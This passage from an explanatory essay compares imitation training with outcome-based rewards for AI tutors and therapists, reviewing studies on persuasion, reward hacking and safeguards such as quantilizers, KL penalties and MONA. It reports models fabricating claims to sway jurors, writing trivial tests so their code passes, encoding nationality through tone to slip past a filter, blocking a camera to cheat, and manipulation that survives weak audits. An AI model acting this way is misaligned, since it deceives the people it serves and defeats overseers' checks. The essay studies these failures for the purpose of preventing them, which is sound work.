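Copying clean conversations helped in every case, though for the larger model, copying the stronger teacher worked barely better than the instructions had. Even the best result left more than half of the misaligned strategies in place. The AI judge may have missed some bad demonstrations, but much of what remained probably came from behavior the models had learned earlier.

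Imitation can also undo a model's existing safeguards. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) wanted a small Llama model to make texts more persuasive. The model refused, even though they had chosen a version altered to refuse fewer requests. It complied after they trained it to imitate conspiracy websites. Tutors' transcripts differ greatly from conspiracy websites and might not weaken safeguards, but a company would still have to retest them after imitation training.

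### Choosing demonstrations by their results

If a company trains an AI to copy only the 10% of its therapists with the best results, a habit can become at most ten times as common in the AI as it was among all the therapists. That limit disappears if the developer then repeatedly selects the model's own replies with the best results and trains the model to copy them.

Suppose an AI tutor writes two replies to the stuck student, and the developer trains it on whichever gets the higher score. Playing on fear always scores highest in that example, so the developer keeps it whenever either reply contains it. If the tutor starts with the practitioners' rate of 1%, then:

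```
share of fear after one round     = 1 − 0.99²    ≈  2%
share of fear after three rounds  = 1 − 0.99⁸    ≈  8%
share of fear after five rounds   = 1 − 0.99³²   ≈ 28%
share of fear after seven rounds  = 1 − 0.99¹²⁸  ≈ 72%
```

Although each round trains the tutor only by imitation, the tutor ends up behaving much as it would if it were optimized for outcomes. Williams and colleagues' chatbots, which learned to encourage vulnerable users' harmful habits, also went through repeated rounds of selection by ratings.

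How much this matters depends on whether manipulation gets better results than honest methods. Wei and colleagues examined 8,800 courtroom conversations, allowing for differences between trials, models and instructions. The strategies most strongly linked to a juror leaning towards conviction included misrepresentation, false information and "belief coercion", such as pressing the juror to change their mind. But some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also positively linked to it. A developer who kept the most successful conversations would probably have kept more of both kinds of strategy.

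### A comparison in political persuasion

No published experiment seems to have trained one tutor on practitioners' transcripts and another on long-term results, then compared how often each manipulates people. The closest comparison comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 42,357 UK adults, many of whom took part more than once. Chatbots tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

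In the second experiment, the researchers compared two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. They trained some to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment. For others, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one that the reward model predicted would move the person's opinion furthest.

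Without either method, a conversation moved opinions by 7.3 points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could be chance, and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Choosing replies this way made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Across all three experiments, giving the AI information about the person added 0.43 points.

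Selecting replies by their effect on people made the chatbot more persuasive and less accurate, while copying made it more accurate and hardly more persuasive. Defenders of imitation would predict this, but the results support imitation less than they first appear to.

The copied dialogues came from AI models, not from practitioners. The researchers also chose them by results. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the person's starting opinion, the issue and personal details, then kept the quarter of dialogues after which people's opinions moved furthest beyond the prediction. The experiment therefore compares imitation of dialogues selected by results with a stronger kind of selection by results, and has no version that copied unselected dialogues.

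The filter may have had little effect because it was so noisy. Suppose that the dialogue accounted for 1% of the leftover variation in people's final opinions, the people themselves accounted for the rest, and the standard deviation was 15 points. The 1% and the 15 points are invented for illustration. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected dialogues would really have been better by 0.01 × 1.27 × 15, or about 0.2 points. Even a perfect copy would have gained only that much, which is close to the 0.26 actually found. A company with a more accurate filter might get a much more persuasive copy.

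Another possible explanation for the gain in accuracy is that the Llama models copied better-informed models. Hackenburg and colleagues had excluded dialogues from the least persuasive models, most of them small, and among models with the same chat training, the larger ones made more accurate claims.

The reward-model result also needs care because the reward model only chose between replies and never trained the chatbot. Full reinforcement learning might have had larger effects on both persuasion and accuracy. The reward was the predicted change in opinion by the end of a short conversation, which is closer to rewarding a tutor for persuading a student to take a course than for what the student can do at the end of it. The researchers contacted some participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained, but they didn't use those answers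 for training.

Inaccuracy isn't the same as manipulation, either. A chatbot's careless error can mislead a student without exploiting a weakness in her. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the reward model added about one claim per conversation. In a separate test, the researchers told a Llama model to invent facts, which made its claims less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The reward model probably favoured replies full of information, and the errors were a side effect.

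#### When copying does make a model more persuasive

Dalmiere and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They first trained their small Llama model to imitate conspiracy websites, then to imitate arguments that Anthropic had collected for research on persuasion. Finally, they used preference optimization, which makes the model more likely to produce the more successful of two arguments and less likely to produce the other. Success meant how far an argument had changed readers' opinions, so this last stage was training on results. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues and compared their opinions before and after.

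Copying arguments increased the average change of opinion by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. So imitation can make a model more persuasive, even without a reward for changing minds.

The two experiments may not conflict. A model that has just learned to write like a conspiracy website has a lot to learn about arguing, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' models could already persuade people when told to. Dalmiere and colleagues' last stage also reused the arguments that the model had already copied, so it may have added little. Oddly, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral texts did in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, although a single message from the related GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment. Both experiments used political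 texts and neither measured manipulation, but a company can't rely on imitation to leave a chatbot's persuasiveness unchanged.

### Filtered imitation in a simulated market

El and Zou report that training models to win over an audience raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The two figures come from different training methods, only one of which is filtered imitation.

In that method, called rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two pitches for the same product and 20 simulated customers chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred, using the ordinary imitation loss. In the other method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what customers thought of each pitch. "Sales" here means how far above 50% the trained model's pitches scored in head-to-head contests with the untrained model's.

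| Model and method | Sales (points above 50%) | Misleading pitches before and after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, filtered imitation | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, filtered imitation | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 39.6% |

For Llama, filtered imitation produced the whole rise in sales, and deception rose much less than the headline suggests. For Qwen, a small model from Alibaba, deception rose by more than half while sales hardly changed. But that was an increase from about nine misleading pitches to about fifteen across 1,024 products, which could be chance.

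El and Zou also trained the models to win votes and to get engagement on social media, and the three tasks together give stronger evidence. Filtered imitation increased the harmful behaviour in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. The exception was Llama, whose share fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

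Training used the choices of simulated customers, but the gains partly carried over to real people. Participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the later version in 56.2% of 925 choices.

The habits of human tutors would limit what an AI tutor could learn from their transcripts. El and Zou's models had no such limit because they copied their own outputs. Each started with what it had already learned about selling, and the audience's votes determined which parts it kept. A company does the same thing if it filters its AI tutor's conversations by student ratings and trains the next version on the highest-rated ones, even if it calls the training imitation.

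### Imitation first, results afterwards

Companies will probably train models by imitation first and then on outcomes, and the courtroom experiments suggest that outcome training can quickly undo what imitation achieved. When Wei and colleagues rewarded models for moving the juror towards conviction, with only a small extra reward for correct formatting, the models used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per trial. With a sceptical juror, made-up claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also made up more claims in settings they hadn't trained on, including one where a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to change their habits.

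Models that first learned from clean conversations soon returned to misaligned strategies under the same reward. Those that had copied GPT-5.4-mini also got worse, but remained better than models without such training. They used the forbidden strategies even though their written reasoning showed that they could identify them.

The models sometimes accepted their own made-up claims as true when asked about them, so some of these claims weren't lies in the ordinary sense. This happened more often when the models were still in the prosecutor's role and after further training on results. Training a model to spot fabrications made it almost perfect at that task but hardly reduced its use of misaligned strategies. It makes little difference to the person on the other side whether the model could tell that a claim was false.

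Made-up claims tended to go with success before the AI juror in these trials, whereas instructions to invent facts brought no significant gain with Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants. If AI jurors are easier to fool than people, the courtroom experiments exaggerate how strongly a reward would favour fabrication in conversations with real students. A tutor trained on simulated students would still learn to fabricate, because fabrication would succeed during training, and it would do the same with real students whether or not it worked on them.

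## Methods that combine practitioners' judgement with measured results

If an AI tutor is trained to imitate practitioners and then rewarded for results, it can lose much of what it learned from imitation. Several methods try to prevent this. Some limit how far the tutor can move from what practitioners do while it is trained on results, and others use practitioners' judgement in place of the results.

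### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the problem by describing a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the moves practitioners might make by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often practitioners use them. When q is 1, it purely imitates practitioners, and as q approaches 0, it always makes the highest-scoring move that any practitioner makes.

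In the invented example of the stuck student, playing on fear scores highest and accounts for 1% of practitioners' moves. Guiding questions score second highest and account for 39%, so together they make up the top 40%. With q at 0.4, the quantilizer plays on fear 1/40 of the time and asks a guiding question 39/40 of the time.

| q | Guiding question | Playing on fear | Average measured score | Average true benefit |
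|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 39% | 1% | 4.73 | 4.29 |
| 0.4 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 6.08 | 5.73 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 6.30 | 4.90 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 7.50 | 0.50 |

A moderate q gives much better results than imitation. Below about 0.06 the quantilizer does worse than imitation, although the measured score keeps rising.

A quantilizer can make a move at most 1/q times as common as it is among practitioners. The moves in the top fraction have a combined probability of q, so the quantilizer multiplies their probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. A move that practitioners make with probability f ends up with probability f/q if it lies wholly in the top fraction, less if it straddles the cut-off, and 0 if it falls below. Filtered imitation has the same limit because a single round of it is a rough quantilizer.

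This limit on probabilities is also a limit on harm. Let the hidden cost of a move be the amount by which its score exceeds its true benefit. That is 14 for playing on fear, 3 for giving the answer and 0 for the other two moves, so practitioners' average hidden cost is 0.01 × 14 + 0.10 × 3, or 0.44. Since no move becomes more than 1/q times as common, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is at most 0.44/q:

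```
true benefit  ≥  average score − 0.44 / q
              =  6.08 − 0.44 / 0.4
              =  4.98
```

The developer needs to know only how much harm practitioners' moves do on average, not which moves do it. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes Taylor's further result that no other way of choosing among practitioners' moves can guarantee a better result, provided the score never understates a benefit by more than a known amount.

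That condition could easily fail in therapy. Suppose a few replies prevent a suicide but barely improve the symptom score. Their benefit can offset the harm from other moves, making practitioners' average hidden cost look small. A quantilizer may drop those replies because their scores are ordinary, and keep the harmful moves. Carey proves that if scores can understate benefits without limit, only pure imitation still has a guarantee.

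Carey also tested quantilizers in three computer games, training them to imitate the human playthroughs that ranked highest on a flawed score. In all three games, they did better than a system trained to maximize that score. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two, including the only game where the guarantee applied. Part of the reason may be that a strict quantilizer has far fewer demonstrations to learn from.

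A tutoring company would face a further problem with long conversations. If it applies a q of 0.4 to each reply separately, a manipulative plan that takes six replies can become about 244 (2.5⁶) times as common. To keep the limit at 2.5 for the whole year, the company would have to rank whole years of tutoring, and it has few of those.

It would also have to choose q without knowing the true benefits. Farquhar and colleagues consider it difficult both to choose q and to decide whose behaviour to start from. Even with the best q in the example, about 98% of students would meet the fear tactic at least once over 150 sessions, compared with 78% under pure imitation.

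### Penalizing departures from the imitator

Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without the penalty, training may exploit errors in the reward model. In its standard form, training maximizes:

```
E[score] − λ × KL(model, imitator)

KL(model, imitator) = sum over all moves of  p × log(p / f)
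```

Here p is the probability the model gives a move, and f is the probability the imitator gives it. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty.

The model that does best on this formula makes each move with a probability proportional to f × e^(score/λ). The same rule, with β equal to 1/λ, described the tutor's gradual training on exam marks, so the results are the same. The average true benefit is 4.45 at a penalty weight of 2 and 2.42 at a weight of 1, and no weight raises it above about 4.55.

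Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this kind of training amounts to updating a belief about what a good reply looks like. The imitator is the starting belief, and the score is the evidence. If the evidence is misleading, as the exam mark is here, the update makes the belief less accurate.

The quantilizer does much better in this example even when both methods depart equally far from the imitator. With q at 0.4, its KL is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. A penalized model with the same KL has a true benefit of only about 2.9. KL grows with the logarithm of how much more common a move has become, so raising the fear tactic from 1% to 7% adds only 0.07 × log 7, or about 0.14. A quantilizer directly limits how much more common any move can become. But 0.4 is the ideal q for this example, which a developer wouldn't know.

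#### Why the penalty can fail

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage a bad score can do but doesn't correct the score. It adds that some recent large training runs have worked well without a penalty. Those runs used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems, where errors in the score probably matter less than in therapy.

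Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely when the score has *heavy-tailed* errors, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks only slowly as the error gets larger. Suppose a trick scores 10,000 by mistake and the imitator uses it once in a million replies. A model that uses it once in a thousand replies raises its average score by about 10, while its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.006. It could behave exactly like the imitator the rest of the time, so the student would gain nothing.

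The same researchers show that a weaker penalty can produce large real gains if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true benefit. The two reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed. An exam mark has a maximum, so it can't produce the extreme form of this failure. A score based on total hours of use or money spent might come closer to it.

A more general problem is that the penalty keeps the model close to a copy of the practitioners, not to the practitioners themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a good imitator has to give some probability to actions practitioners would never take, because it can't rule them out in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty keeps a response's probability at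 zero if the imitator gives it zero, but this helps little when the imitator rules out almost no responses completely.

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument on a language model that played a teacher. They rewarded it for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, as rated by another model. The imitator was the language model before this training, and they limited the teacher's total KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 per conversation. With the limit at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, which counted as a neutral reply and earned half the maximum reward. Silence also left room for many more replies. With the limit at 10, the teacher also said nothing, but less consistently.

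A KL divergence of 10 from the imitator is enough for the trained teacher to adopt behaviour to which the imitator assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you", so the imitator had apparently overestimated the probability of this silence. After a few silent turns it also predicted more silence, so the teacher could stay silent while adding almost nothing to the KL divergence. An AI judge preferred the untrained teacher to the more heavily trained one in 88.7% of comparisons.

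The total KL divergence over a long relationship therefore matters more than the average per reply. If a tutor diverges from the imitator by only 0.01 per reply, the total reaches 30 over 3,000 replies. With that total, the tutor could adopt a year-long pattern of behaviour that the imitator would have a one in ten trillion chance of producing.

#### Better penalties

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases the penalty on differences between the situations that the system and the demonstrators end up in, rather than between their actions. It measures those differences with chi-squared, which rises much faster than KL when something rare becomes common. Raising the fear tactic from 1% to 30% adds about 1 to KL but more than 8 to chi-squared. In the paper's experiments, comparing situations worked better than the usual penalty on actions. For a tutor, this could mean penalizing a rise in the number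 of students who end up in the easier course, even if each reply looked innocent.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several language-model experiments. It helps with errors in a reward model, but if students can get higher marks by taking an easier course, a reward model that predicts marks accurately will still favour the fear tactic.

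Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which would give each response the lowest probability that any plausible model of the practitioners gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. They prove that a system that stays close to this imitator will, with high probability, also stay close to the real practitioners. But they had no practical way to build one, and a tutor that asks for help needs a human tutor on call.

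### Approval from a far-sighted overseer

MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method, keeps measured long-term results out of the reward altogether. Its full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each response, training maximizes:

```
immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the response's future usefulness
```

An experienced teacher might oversee an AI tutor by reading the conversation so far and judging whether a reply will help the student in the coming months.

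In the invented example, this method reaches the full benefit of 6 if the overseer rates the guiding question highest. Imitation would need practitioners to ask the question every time. Here they only have to recognise it as the best move, which they may do even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. But a teacher who believes in learning styles will also approve replies based on them, so the method passes on false beliefs that practitioners share.

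Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA limits a system's *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a tutor's reply affects the student's next state, and through it all her later states and the rewards that depend on them, so the tutor has a control incentive over the rest of the year. Under MONA, its incentive covers only the reply's immediate effect and the two rewards for the reply. A tutor replying in November therefore gains nothing by arranging for her to sit an easier exam in June. However, it still has an incentive to make the reply look better to the overseer than it is.

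#### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a language model that wrote computer programs. The model first wrote ten tests for a program, and a second model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. An AI tutor would be in a similar position if it wrote the quizzes that the company later used to judge it.

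With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it did better on the held-back tests. Both versions had the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later success, which encouraged the model to write easy tests.

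#### What the method leaves unsolved

The method can't stop *single-step* failures, in which one response earns a high reward without any preparation in earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written a program that recognised the test questions and returned stored answers. The researchers argue that such failures are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, and advise developers to keep each step small enough to judge.

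They also accept that their method will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it need not do worse than imitation. They prove that the system's expected measured results are at least as good as an expert's if the overseer accurately estimates how well the expert would do after each response. A real teacher's estimates will be much less accurate, especially about results months away.

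If a company replaced the teacher's estimates with a model that predicts June marks, the original problem would return. In the invented example, that model would rate the fear tactic highest, because students exposed to it get high marks. Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on loan decisions. One model had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second model used the summary to decide on the loan. When approval of the summary depended on how that decision turned out, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

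Human judgement is expensive, so a developer would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this kind of learned approval in a simple game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original results, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, and one trained with MONA and perfect approval never did. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath's training ran for only 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so the low figure may mostly reflect too little training.

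Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, because their chatbots served shoppers better when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before judging the advice. Farquhar and colleagues reply that outcome-based feedback can reward plans that span several steps. Both can be right, because they address different failures. Waiting for the outcome suits a single piece of advice, such as which course to take. For a year of therapy, it is probably safer to have each reply judged by a supervisor who isn't the person receiving it.

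### Inferring practitioners' goals

Developers could also infer practitioners' goals from their choices, then train a system to achieve those goals. For example, tutors want students to be able to solve equations alone, and a system trained towards that goal might find better ways to reach it than the tutors have. Moving students to an easier course to raise their exam marks would not serve that goal.

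The usual assumption is that people choose an option more often when they value it more. In the invented example, practitioners explain 50% of the time and ask a question 39% of the time, so this method infers that they value explaining slightly more. Playing on fear gets the lowest inferred value. A system that optimized these values would always explain, for a benefit of 4. It would never play on fear but would do slightly worse than the imitator. Data from many different situations might reveal the practitioners' goals better.

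The deeper problem is that practitioners often choose something unpleasant or worthless in itself because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a system can do when it mistakes such a means for the goal. Its example has three states, each with a true reward per step: an ordinary state (0), a means (−1) and an end (a large number, M). The system has to pass through the means to reach the end. It then returns to the ordinary state and usually waits a long time before it can reach the means again. It can also choose to stay at the means.

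Suppose M is 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps. If the system wrongly infers a reward of 1 for the means, the two strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Inferred reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the end | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the means | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The system stays at the means for ever, which is the worst possible strategy. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of means with ends leads to this result if the end is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can cause the confusion. The method assumes that people choose between short episodes according to the rewards within them, but people also consider what each episode will lead to. In the simplest case, the method treats a state's entire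 future value as an immediate reward.

#### The therapist that never finishes

Marklund and colleagues apply this to an imagined AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A common treatment exposes patients to whatever triggers a compulsion, such as hand-washing, and asks them to resist it. Patients might start by resisting for one minute and gradually build up to much longer. A human therapist comparing two transcripts will prefer the one in which the patient resists for a minute, because that is a step towards recovery.

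A system that learns its reward from such choices may treat a minute of resistance as valuable in itself. Sessions and their rewards end when the patient recovers, so the system can get the most reward by having the patient repeat short periods of resistance and never move on to longer ones. This can happen even when the therapists are honest and the symptom score is well chosen. The patient may feel that the therapy is going well, because every session contains a small success.

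The therapist is hypothetical, but similar behaviour has occurred in video games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent that had learned its reward from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

A company would probably notice and correct an AI therapist that never moved past one-minute exercises. Marklund and colleagues warn that the system might then get stuck on another intermediate step. A more general remedy, which they trace to work from 1999, is to reward progress in a way that doesn't change which overall strategy is best. Repeating a one-minute exercise would then earn no extra reward.

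MONA avoids this trap even though its overseer also rewards steps for what they lead to. It never adds up approval over future sessions, so the system can't gain by collecting the same approval repeatedly. At each session it compares only the available next steps, and a good supervisor will rate five minutes above another single minute once the patient is ready.

### Using results only to check finished systems

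A company could also train its tutor on practitioners' demonstrations or approval and use delayed outcomes only to test the finished tutor. It would give the tutor to randomly chosen students, compare their unaided exam marks with other students' marks, and follow up months later. This avoids the credit assignment problem and requires far fewer students than training on the marks directly.

The results can still change the product if the company uses them to choose between versions. Making one such choice is fairly safe. If the company releases the best of five versions, any habit is at most five times as likely to appear in the released tutor as in a version picked at random, for the same reason that a quantilizer has a limit. Someone also has to build each version, which gives people a chance to read its conversations before release.

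The limit soon becomes very weak if the company repeats the process. Suppose it trains five new versions of its tutor each year, starting from the previous winner. Each version is equally likely to play on students' fear twice as often as that winner or half as often, and the versions are otherwise alike. If playing on fear raises exam marks and the company measures marks perfectly, it will release a version that does so twice as often whenever there is one, which has a 31/32 chance of happening each year. A tutor that starts out playing on fear 1% of the time then has about an 85% chance of doing so 32% of the time after five years. Although no training step rewarded the tutor for exam marks, choosing the version with the best marks each year slowly had the same effect.

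Noise in real measurements would slow this process at first. In the invented example, going from 1% to 2% raises the average score by only about 0.04 points, so the company would often pick the wrong version. Going from 16% to 32% raises it by about 0.7 points, which is much easier to detect. Selection would therefore become more effective as the tactic became more harmful. The company could also unintentionally speed up this process by testing more versions, or by running a new trial every month instead of every year.

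Using the results only to reject bad versions is safer but has a similar weakness. Suppose an audit rejects 80% of the manipulative versions of an AI tutor and none of the good ones. If 10% of the versions a company trains are manipulative, only about 2% of those that pass will be, but if 90% are manipulative, about 64% of those that pass will be. A company that keeps adjusting its training until a version passes may end up with manipulation that the audit can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, though they note that training usually uses data more efficiently than evolution does.

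A company can reduce this risk by setting aside some measurements that it never uses to decide which version to release. It might choose versions by students' exam marks, for example, and have outside researchers track the students' anxiety, course choices and complaints. If marks rise over several releases while those other measures get worse, the researchers have evidence that selection is favouring something other than good teaching. But if the company starts choosing versions by the researchers' measures too, it will need new ones for its checks.
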